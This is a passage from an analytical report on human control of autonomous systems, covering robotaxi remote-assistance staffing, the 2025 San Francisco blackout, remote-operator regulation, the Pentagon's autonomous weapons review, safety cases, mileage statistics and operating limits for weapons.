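vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × seconds per request ÷ 3,600.

If 1,000 cars each make one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, an average of about 8.3 operators are busy. At ten requests per car an hour, the average is about 83.

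A company needs more operators than the average workload would require because requests arrive irregularly. If the quiet fleet has nine operators, a standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and variable handling times, gives an average wait of 34 seconds before someone picks up a car's request. Adding three operators cuts that wait to about one and a half seconds.

But those 12 operators can answer at most 1,440 requests an hour. Suppose conditions change so that each car has a question after every six minutes of driving, on average, and cannot move until it gets an answer. Each moving car then generates ten requests an hour, so the operators can keep only 144 cars moving. The other 856 are stopped, nearly all of them waiting for a free operator. Cars that settle some questions by themselves would do better, but a staff that is large enough on a normal day may still be far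 too small in an emergency.

Hiring enough staff for the busiest hour would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. Zoox says it monitors its agents' workload and, if necessary, calls in more staff, moves requests to another centre or reduces the number of available robotaxis. Reducing the number of robotaxis is probably the most dependable option if the company acts before the cars get stuck, because it doesn't require finding trained people at short notice.

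### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state's utilities commission that some lights failed as early as noon without notable trouble for the cars, but that at about 5 pm requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service.

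Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or emergency workers retrieved it after the others. Waymo notes that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this figure probably counts stops, since Waymo had far fewer cars there.

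SFCTA reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Each car may have been acting cautiously by waiting for permission, but waiting in a junction can cause harm, and much more when many cars do it together. A Stanford CIS commentary notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents who helped one car at a time might not have been able to clear the jam.

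One possible explanation comes from the staffing formula. If each of the 829 cars had made ten 30-second requests an hour, they would have kept 69 agents busy, about as many as Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed just over 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every crossing had required a request and half the crossings had fallen within one hour, 29 agents could have handled the requests at 30 seconds each.

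Something else must therefore have contributed, unless nearly all the staff were busy elsewhere. Requests may have taken much longer than 30 seconds in chaotic traffic, or only some agents may have been certified to answer them. Cars that never got across would also have added requests not counted in the 7,000 crossings. The connection between cars and agents may also have been poor, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out cellular networks. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right without knowing the number of requests and how long each one took.

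Waymo has released this information slowly. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in early January a Waymo representative declined to tell the commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo disclosed the number three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, it would not give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, although a rough ratio could already be estimated from its February figures.

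Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This is only partly convincing, because engineers had programmed the cars to ask for confirmation. Waymo says it introduced these checks out of caution in its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to a larger fleet. As a management fix, it now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole area as blacked out so that cars there ask less often, which replaces some human confirmation with design control.

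### What the law asks of remote operators

California has regulated remote staff since 2018, when it first allowed tests of cars with nobody inside. Under the definition in the California DMV's *California Code of Regulations*, a remote operator "may also have the ability" to drive the vehicle or bring it to a safe stop, so this ability was optional. Firlej and Taeihagh, however, read the rules as requiring remote operators who could take over the controls if needed. The Eno Center for Transportation read them the same way in *California Allows Autonomous Test Vehicles to Operate without a Driver* and concluded that such cars were really at Level 2 or 3, with a remote human controller.

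To test a driverless vehicle in California, a company had to certify that it could monitor the vehicle continuously over a two-way communication link, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2018) explained. Under the California DMV's *Manufacturer's Permit to Test Autonomous Vehicles That Do Not Require a Driver*, it also had to train its remote operators and make sure they held the right class of licence. The state did not require that these operators be able to intervene, so Firlej and Taeihagh's main example of remote control in road transport could in practice have been remote monitoring without an override.

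The California DMV approved a thorough revision of its autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026, announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The new rules distinguish a "remote driver", who performs some or all of the driving in real time, from a "remote assistant", who gives the car information or advice. An assistant may also give the car a new goal or alert it that it needs to make a safe stop. According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, the rules set licensing and training standards for both jobs.

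Some of the new provisions address problems like San Francisco's. A company's safety case for driverless cars (its structured argument that the system is safe enough) must describe what triggers a request for help, how quickly staff respond and what data they see. Emergency officials can order a company to direct its cars out of an area. Companies must also answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds, according to Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs*. City officials complained at the March hearing that Waymo had once taken almost an hour to respond.

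Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required a "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles in approved areas. If a car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must stop and propose a manoeuvre. The supervisor decides whether to approve it, but the car must not carry it out if doing so would endanger people. The supervisor must also be able to switch off the automated driving at any time. If the connection to the supervisor fails, the car must bring itself to a safe stop.

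A German supervisor is therefore in the loop for exceptional manoeuvres. The supervisor can also switch off the system and so is on the loop as well, but only weakly, because the law does not require continuous monitoring. A 2022 ordinance required supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, which seems more useful for diagnosing a fault than for judging a junction from video. Germany regulates remote driving separately and has allowed it on a trial basis since December 2025.

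Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company licensed as an operator will have the main responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on journeys where nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to drive. The Act does not require a person who can steer the vehicle remotely. It leaves the details to regulations, and the government has planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales advised against allowing remote drivers located abroad, because British authorities could hardly enforce the law against them.

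Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the power cut showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote operations. The British approach suits that problem better than a rule about individual qualifications. Even if every agent on duty that evening had answered correctly, cars could still have blocked junctions, because agents don't decide how many colleagues are working or how many cars are on the road. But a general duty to respond to problems will need a maximum response time, and companies should have to show that they can meet it when a large part of their fleet sends requests for help at the same time.

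## Review, testing and certification as control

People make decisions about an autonomous system throughout its life. Before a robotaxi leaves its depot, for example, they decide how many agents will be on duty and what the car will do if it loses its connection. They specify what a system should do, check that it does so, approve it, monitor its performance and withdraw it if it performs badly. Firlej and Taeihagh place most of this work under design control, though whether it amounts to human control is disputed.

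| Step | Question | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Specify | What should the machine do, and where? | That the specification covers every situation that will arise |
| Verify | Does the machine meet its specification? | That the specification is right |
| Validate | Does a machine built this way suit its real use? | How it copes with situations nobody thought of |
| Test | How does it behave in chosen conditions? | How it behaves in others, or how often rare failures occur |
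| Approve | Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Anything new about the machine |
| Monitor | How does it behave in service? | That it is safe before the first failure |
| Withdraw | Should people stop or change it? | That the repaired version has no new faults |

The software in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe was designed to suppress braking for one second. Verification alone would not have caught this flaw, because the software worked as its engineers intended. Validation might have caught it, had someone asked what would happen if the operator was looking at a phone during that second.

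Approval makes a particular official accountable for accepting the risk, but it adds no evidence about that risk. It is a check only if the official can refuse and has enough information to know when to do so.

### The legal review of weapons

A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its own weapons since the 1970s. Its manual on the law of war gives reviewers three questions:

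1. Is the weapon's intended use calculated to cause superfluous injury, meaning suffering that serves no military purpose?
2. Is the weapon inherently indiscriminate?
3. Does it belong to a class of weapons that the law specifically prohibits, such as chemical weapons?

Whether a weapon causes superfluous injury depends mostly on its warhead, so autonomy hardly affects that question, and no treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class. The difficult question is whether a weapon is inherently indiscriminate. This test is lenient, because a weapon that users can aim lawfully in some setting will usually pass. Software that mistakes one bus in ten for an armoured vehicle might never cause harm in an empty desert, but it would be disastrous in a city. A reviewer who approves such a weapon therefore needs to specify where commanders may use it.

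Lawyers also depend on engineers for the facts. The law sets no maximum error rate, so someone has to decide whether 2% is acceptable, and whether tests on a range in Nevada are good evidence of how a weapon will perform in a European town. The Pentagon requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a full one before fielding. At the preliminary stage, the lawyers have a design and a test plan but few results, so they can reject a plainly unlawful idea but can't say much about one that might be lawful.

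Even a thorough review cannot establish that a particular attack will be lawful. Proportionality depends on who is near the target at the time, which no one can know when the weapon is still a prototype.

### Testing and senior approval

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires testing and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials. The testing requirements apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Developers must test hardware and software in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, and must look for unanticipated behaviour. They must also run cyber tests and check that any AI is robust.

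The duties continue after the initial operational tests. If developers change the software, they must check that critical safety features still work. If the weapon acquires a new "operating state", roughly a new mode of behaviour, testers must find out how it behaves in that state. The armed service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the environment that require more testing.

Much of this depends on the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office sets the standards for realistic testing and for collecting data after fielding. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half. The formal duties didn't change, but the office has fewer people to check whether the services fulfil them.

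Autonomous weapons outside the exempt categories also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The third official is the head of research before development and the head of acquisition before fielding.

| | Before development | Before fielding |
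|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, training and procedures allow for it |
| Testing | Plans exist | Testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions |
| Failures | The design minimises them | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Correction | No separate requirement | Testers have shown that people can reprogram the weapon quickly |
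| Law | Preliminary review | Full review |

Officials see only plans in the first round, but it is still worthwhile because a basic design is hard to change later, as the Army found with the Patriot. In the second round they see results, which are much better evidence, but the weapon is harder to reject by then because the Pentagon may have spent years and billions of dollars on it.

A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This rule is sensible, but someone has to judge what counts as a substantial change. A series of software updates could change a weapon's behaviour considerably even if each one seemed too minor for a new review.

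The policy also sets no numerical limit on failures. According to its glossary, developers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which does not mean the lowest possible risk. That is reasonable, because a weapon that never fired would avoid the risk but have no military use. But outsiders cannot tell what level of risk the officials accept.

The public has no good record of how often officials refuse to approve a weapon or require changes to it, though such a record would be strong evidence that the review works. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congress gets more information. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes a legal duty to send the defence committees an annual report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment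 of lethal autonomous weapons.

### The urgent-need waiver

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved in the two rounds may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The policy does not define urgent need or set an expiration date for waivers.

The waiver covers the senior review. Other parts of the document require testing and a legal review, so a weapon that receives a waiver should still go through both. However, officials outside the programme would not check that this work had been done properly.

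A good argument for having a waiver is that if soldiers face a new kind of drone attack, waiting a year for signatures could lead to more deaths than a hasty approval. But this supports a temporary waiver, with a full review once the emergency has eased, better than an indefinite one. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, which at least makes it harder for exceptions to become routine unnoticed.

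### What changed between 2012 and 2023

A defence official called the 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). This is mostly fair, since the requirement for testing followed by two senior approvals dates from 2012, but several details changed.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised weapons exempt from senior review | Those defending crewed platforms and staffed bases | Also those defending deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
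| Waiver | Expressly left the legal review in force | Does not mention the legal review, which other provisions still require |
| AI | No separate principles | Must follow the Pentagon's AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020 |
| Support for reviewers | No standing group | A working group of lawyers, testers and policy staff; a flowchart |

The working group is probably the most useful addition, because it can advise a programme early on whether its weapon needs review. The wider exemption, by contrast, lets more weapons skip review. A gun that protects an uncrewed boat may be far from any sailor, and losing the boat would kill nobody on its own side, so the case for letting software fire within seconds is weaker than it is for a crewed ship. The exemption still applies only to supervised weapons that attack equipment, which limits the risk to people but doesn't remove it, since an attacking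 boat or aircraft may have a crew.

### The update ordered in 2026

As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the update that President Trump ordered in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Congress may learn of a change before the public does, because the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of making it.

Until the revised directive is published, the memorandum is the best guide to its contents. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Taken literally, that definition could cover a munition that nobody can stop in flight, as long as engineers can correct the next one.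 If the revised directive adopted this definition without keeping the present rules on deactivation, it would weaken direct control considerably.

The memorandum also required the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, by early October. Officials may keep some of these methods secret. The present policy does little to ensure that test results from different weapons can be compared, and the new methods could make comparison easier if the services adopt them.

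Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 text as a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contained more continuity than change. Gallego is more worried. He points out that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after a friendly-fire or civilian-harm incident, which gives an adversary a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. Testers would therefore need to examine whether someone could deliberately provoke a failure, as well as how often failures occur by chance.

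The current directive sets out how to approve weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, but some descriptions of it in the debate are misleading. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports a defence official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop.

A separate memo on counter-drone systems better shows how the Pentagon tries to speed up reviews. Hegseth signed it on 28 September, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Approvers must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, and must issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Lawyers should generally finish within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment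 to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates new risk. Some details may have changed since, because Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

Reusing test results makes sense when the conditions are the same. A gun that shot down drones safely at one desert base will probably do so at another, but those results are poor evidence of where its shells would land near a town. The memo also requires a signed explanation for each refusal, which gives a busy official a reason to approve. This matters because counter-drone weapons can be exempt from senior review, so the ordinary legal and safety reviews may be the only ones they get.

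The pressure for quick approvals will probably increase. The Pentagon wants its new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### Self-certification of vehicles

In the United States, each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet safety standards, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes under a 1966 law. No official has to approve a new car model before it goes on sale. NHTSA buys some vehicles to test, investigates suspected defects and can order recalls.

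Testing works fairly well for brakes and seat belts, because anyone can repeat the test and get much the same result. It works less well for driving, since no federal standard yet tests how well an automated system drives as a whole. NHTSA's June 2026 proposal on braking in cars without brake pedals illustrates this gap. According to Mondaq, a car without manual controls would still have to stop within the distance required of other cars, but NHTSA would measure that distance from the moment the driving software sends the command to brake. Uber's car could have passed such a test, because its brakes worked and it failed to stop only because its software didn't send that command.

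A driverless car can meet every federal standard even if nobody outside the company has examined its driving. States can add their own conditions, as California does, but the federal government mainly acts after something goes wrong. In 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Such a recall can fix a whole fleet through a software update, much faster than repairing cars one by one, but these cars had already driven among road workers before Waymo withdrew them.

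### Safety cases and technical standards

A safety case consists of claims about how safe a system is, evidence for them, and reasoning that connects the two.

Suppose a company claims that its car can avoid pedestrians who cross a dark road away from a crossing. It might divide this claim into three: the sensors detect a person at 80 metres, the software predicts the person's path even if it is unsure what it has detected, and the car can stop in the remaining distance. Track tests could support the claims about sensors and stopping, and simulations could support the claim about prediction. The company then has to explain why this evidence is enough, for example why the simulated pedestrians behave like real ones. If Uber had written out this argument, it would have had trouble supporting the claim about prediction.

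The main weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed the aircraft was safe. A safety case therefore needs an independent assessor who looks for reasons to reject its argument.

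Three voluntary standards help companies build and check such arguments.

| Standard | Concern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems | A short circuit disables the steering |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from a system that works as designed but is not good enough, or that people foreseeably misuse | A camera cannot make out a white lorry against a bright sky |
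| UL 4600 | Whether the safety case for an autonomous product is complete and well supported | The company has no evidence for snow but lets the car drive in it |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily the driver or others could avoid it. The last factor is called controllability. A fault that most drivers could correct by braking gets a less demanding rating than one they could not. A driverless car has no driver to make the correction, so engineers generally have to meet stricter requirements for the same fault.

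The Tempe crash resembles the problems that ISO 21448 covers, because the radar detected the pedestrian and no component broke. Engineers who follow this standard try to find unsafe situations they don't yet know about and reduce the risk from known ones, but they can't prove that they have found them all. To conform to UL 4600, a company must consider a long list of hazards and have evidence for its conclusions. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate, so a conforming company can still choose a safety target that the public would reject.

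### The UN regulation

UNECE's draft regulation on automated driving systems combines a safety case with outside checks. The manufacturer would need an audited safety management system and results from track and road tests. After the cars enter service, the manufacturer would have to monitor them and report serious problems. The cars would have to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver.

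UNECE's working party on automated vehicles approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which was due to vote on it in June. Countries that apply the relevant UN agreement, including Japan and most of Europe, require a public authority to approve a vehicle type before sale. The United States belongs only to a parallel agreement that is compatible with self-certification.

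"Competent and careful" is a better benchmark than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. But it is harder to measure, because police record crashes by all drivers, not just careful ones. Regulators therefore have to estimate what a careful driver would have done in each test, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether such a driver would have slowed down when approaching a parked van that hid the pavement.

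### American plans for assessing performance

In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme called AV STEP. Companies that joined would have reported more about their vehicles and published some of the information, and could have received exemptions from federal standards in return. Independent assessors would have examined the companies' safety work. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026.

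According to Mondaq, the agency concluded that few companies would take part. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, had warned that the reporting burdens would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants. Commenters also disagreed about the independent assessors and how the programme would fit with state rules.

The forecast of low participation is believable, because a company whose cars already meet federal standards can operate them without joining the programme. This is a reason to object to a voluntary programme, but it does not undermine independent assessment itself. The National Safety Council had asked NHTSA to make the programme mandatory, which would have solved the participation problem, though at a higher cost to companies.

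NHTSA is working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, apparently through the performance assessment rulemaking listed as RIN 2127-AM99. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview carried by Claims Journal that the agency would first seek comments to identify "behavioral competencies", with tests to measure performance. He wants standards objective enough for a manufacturer to know with certainty whether its vehicle complies, and hopes to finish them before the president's term ends in January 2029.

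Objective tests suit self-certification and could catch some known failures. Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, and NHTSA could build a test with a bus, a stop sign and a dummy child. But a company could tune its software to the published test, and its car might stop for the yellow bus on the test track but miss one half hidden behind a lorry. NHTSA could reduce this problem by varying the details between tests, but manufacturers would then have less of the certainty Morrison wants to give them. Regulators also can't learn much about the overall crash rate from tests of single skills, because measuring it takes a large number of miles.

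### How many miles are enough?

If fatal crashes happen at random at an average rate of r per mile, the probability of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). A rate is implausible if it would give such a record a probability below, say, 5%. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3. With no fatal crash in n miles, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n.

NHTSA's estimates put the American death rate at about 1.2 per 100 million miles in 2024 and 1.06 in the first half of 2025. A fatal crash kills slightly more than one person on average, so 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles is a fair working figure. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse than this, a company needs

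3 ÷ (1.1 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 273 million miles

without a fatal crash. A single fatal crash raises the requirement to about 431 million miles. By comparison, 10 million clean miles, which may sound impressive, can't rule out a rate 27 times the human one.

It takes much longer to show that a self-driving car is slightly safer than human drivers than to show that it is far safer. If its true fatal crash rate were 20% below the human rate, a company would need roughly 13 billion miles of driving for an 80% chance of demonstrating any improvement.

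A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would take about twelve and a half years to cover 273 million miles. No company can realistically do this before it carries passengers. Regulators therefore have to base their first decision on other evidence, such as a safety case, and use the crash record to check that decision later.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo has by far the largest public record of driverless miles in the United States, with 127 million by the end of September 2025. The company estimates that its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and about 80% fewer crashes with any injury.

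This is strong evidence on injuries. In Waymo's human benchmark, a crash with a serious injury occurs roughly once every four or five million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have more than 25 in 127 million miles. Insurance claims point to a similar conclusion. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found two bodily injury claims in 25.3 million driverless miles, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. Insurance data help because people fail to report many minor crashes to the police, but Waymo employees worked on this study too.

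The record on deaths is much less conclusive. At least two fatal crashes in 2025 involved a Waymo car, and in both another vehicle ran into it from behind. Two fatal crashes in 127 million miles is a rate of about 1.6 per 100 million miles, with a 95% upper bound of about 5. The national figure of 1.1 is not a fair comparison, because it counts a two-car crash once, while the crash appears in both cars' records. Waymo cars caused no fatal crashes, but the 95% upper bound on the rate at which they cause them is still about 2.4 per 100 million miles.

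Waymo reported nearly 200 million miles by February 2026, and at that pace it would have passed 273 million around the middle of the year. Mileage alone doesn't show that the current software is safe, because the calculation assumes that the software was about equally safe throughout, and Waymo has updated it many times. A safe version could have built up most of the clean record before an update introduced a new danger.

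The driving conditions also limit what can be concluded from Waymo's record. Waymo chose which cities to enter, and its cars drove mainly on city streets, since it opened motorway trips to the public only in November 2025. Its later problems in construction zones are a reason for regulators not to assume that a good record on streets carries over to motorways. Injury statistics also leave out some kinds of harm, such as a stalled car blocking an ambulance, or a car passing a school bus without hitting anyone.

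Waymo's record is still useful evidence, even though the data on deaths is incomplete. Most fatal crashes are similar to serious injury crashes but involve more speed or worse luck, so a large reduction in serious injuries makes a higher death rate unlikely. For city streets, this record is good enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

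### Why weapons have less evidence

Armies can't collect this kind of evidence for most autonomous weapons. Waymo's cars cover millions of miles a week, but Patriot units shot at only 11 targets during the invasion of Iraq. In peacetime a weapon may not attack anything for years.

The same formula applies to test firings. If a weapon makes no unintended attack in 100 realistic trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without an unintended attack, which an army can hardly afford if each trial uses a missile. Simulations are cheaper, but they depend on assumptions about what the enemy will do.

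The enemy also has a reason to make those assumptions wrong. Suppose a weapon fails in 90% of encounters with a certain decoy, which appears in one of every 500 tests. The decoy then causes failures in about 0.2% of tests. If the enemy discovers the weakness and uses the decoy in half of all encounters, that rate rises to 45%. Other road users can be careless or even hostile, but very few of them look for ways to make a car's software fail as their job.

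An army may learn little even from real attacks. Investigators can examine the wreck after a car crash, download the car's data and interview witnesses, but after an attack behind enemy lines, nobody may be able to check whether the destroyed lorry carried ammunition or flour. The army can then count a mistaken attack as a success, which makes its failure rate look lower than it is. Governments also keep much of what they do learn secret. A Senate bill described by NOTUS in June 2026 would require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its safety testing. This would help legislators judge the reviews, even if the public never saw the reports.

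Software updates make the shortage worse. The Pentagon wants developers to be able to reprogram weapons quickly, since an enemy's new decoy may require a new response within days. But each significant change makes the earlier trials less relevant, and there may be no time to repeat them. Automated tests can check that an update hasn't broken a known safety feature, but they are less likely to find a new kind of fault.

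The Pentagon has at least set limits on the use of AI to write such updates. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that new department-wide software rules took effect in September 2026. Developers must treat code written by AI as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety. Like an officer who approves targets, the reviewer needs enough time to understand the change, and there may not be enough if the enemy is already using its new decoy.

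## Operating limits and ethical codes fixed in advance

Reviewers often approve a system on condition that its users observe operating limits, which keep it out of situations it handles badly. A commander might allow a munition to attack only warships, in one strait, for half an hour. Some engineers and governments also want machines to have a built-in ethical code that determines what they do when a choice has moral weight.

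### Limits on place, time and target

The fullest scheme of limits for weapons comes from SIPRI, a Swedish research institute on arms control, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020). Something in the surroundings triggers an autonomous weapon's attack, so whoever activates the weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues describe three ways to reduce this uncertainty.

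| Control over | Examples | When people exercise it |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon | Types of target, area, duration, number of munitions, self-destruction outside the area | Designers provide the settings; users choose them before launch |
| The environment | Exclusion zones at sea, fences, warnings to civilians | Before and during the attack |
| Human-machine interaction | Supervision, veto, deactivation | Designers provide the means; operators use them during the attack |

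One type of control can partly make up for another. If the enemy can jam the link to a weapon, its operators can't count on supervising it, so it needs a narrower range of targets and a shorter flight. But Boulanin and colleagues expect most situations to require all three types. Minefields show why one type is often not enough. Armies relied on fences and warning signs to keep civilians out, but these failed so often that a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines.

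The scheme grew out of a workshop at which experts discussed fictional but realistic missions on land, at sea and in the air. They found no single combination of limits that suited every mission. Such an exercise is good for identifying which circumstances matter, but it doesn't measure how well any limit works.

Limits on targets depend on a target profile, which describes a target by features that sensors can recognise, such as its shape, heat pattern or radar signal. A profile can describe what an object looks like but not how people are using it. For example, a militia's pick-up truck may look exactly like a farmer's. Enemy missiles, military radars and warships are easier to profile because they are military however they are used.

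According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armies have mostly used autonomous weapons against certain kinds of objects, in places without civilians and under human supervision, but these constraints are loosening. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those aimed at people. The treaty would limit the targets, area, duration and scale of use of all other autonomous weapons, and require human supervision. A UN expert group has been discussing similar limits.

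For vehicles, the corresponding limit is the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to drive. Engineers can enforce part of it with a geofence, a boundary on the software's map. A domain does little to limit how a car is used if the car doesn't enforce it. In the 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing its road. Tesla's manual advised drivers to use the steering function on motorways without cross traffic, but the car let the driver use it elsewhere. The NTSB asked manufacturers to build in safeguards that restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. California's 2018 rules for driverless cars went further and required companies to certify that their cars could not drive themselves outside the declared domain. Limits on location can be enforced fairly easily with a map, but limits on weather are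 harder to enforce because the car must detect when rain is too heavy for its cameras.

### The same software at sea and over a town

Suppose a loitering weapon, which circles while it searches for a target, homes in on one type of military radar that the enemy mounts on patrol boats and lorries. The weapon flies at 50 metres per second and, to keep the example simple, never mistakes another signal for the radar. One commander sends it over open sea for ten minutes, and another sends an identical weapon over a town for six hours. Six hours is realistic, since Israel's Harpy NG can search for up to nine.

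In ten minutes the weapon can fly only 30 km, so the time limit also limits the area. If surveillance shows no civilian vessels within reach, the commander has a fairly clear idea of what the weapon might hit. In six hours it can fly 1,080 km and cross the town hundreds of times, so the second commander needs a geofence as well. Even inside the geofence, a lorry carrying the radar might park next to a school. The weapon would identify the radar correctly and attack, even though the harm to children could make the strike unlawful.

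The commander's assessment also gets less reliable with time. Suppose relevant changes happen at random, on average once every ten hours at sea and once every three hours in the town. The formula for crash-free miles also gives the probability that the assessment still holds at the end.

| | Ten minutes | Six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 98% | 55% |
| Town | 95% | 14% |

The two intervals are invented, but the results show how much a short time limit can achieve. Ten minutes over the town is still much less acceptable than ten minutes at sea, because the change might be the arrival of a full school bus rather than a fishing boat coming alongside the target.

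The ICRC reads the law as requiring a commander to ensure that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active, taking into account all reasonably foreseeable changes. The commander at sea might manage this, but the one over the town almost certainly could not. A state could argue that this reading is too strict, since it comes from a humanitarian organisation and not a court, but the two launches would have to be judged differently even under a more lenient one. The difference lies entirely in the commander's orders, so inspecting the weapon could not reveal it.

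### Between design and override

These orders are hard to place in the typology. A commander who draws a box on a map at noon for an attack at three o'clock acts after the designers have finished but before there is anything to override. The commander knows which roads refugees are using that day, which no designer could know. But once the weapon is on its way, the commander may be no more able than the designer to respond to anything new.

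Operating limits count as indirect control because people set them beforehand. Of the five types, they are closest to design control, but the requirements listed there, such as software testing and data recorders, don't cover the limits of a particular mission. It would be better to give operating limits their own row, because even if designers must make a weapon accept a time limit, only a rule for commanders can require that the limit be short enough.

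Boulanin and colleagues handle this better, because they separate design, deployment (which includes mission planning) and use. They insist that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace measures that let users judge the specific attack. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* similarly justifies limits on duration and area as a way to enable human judgement about a specific attack. On this view, a time limit matters mainly because it keeps the commander's judgement up to date.

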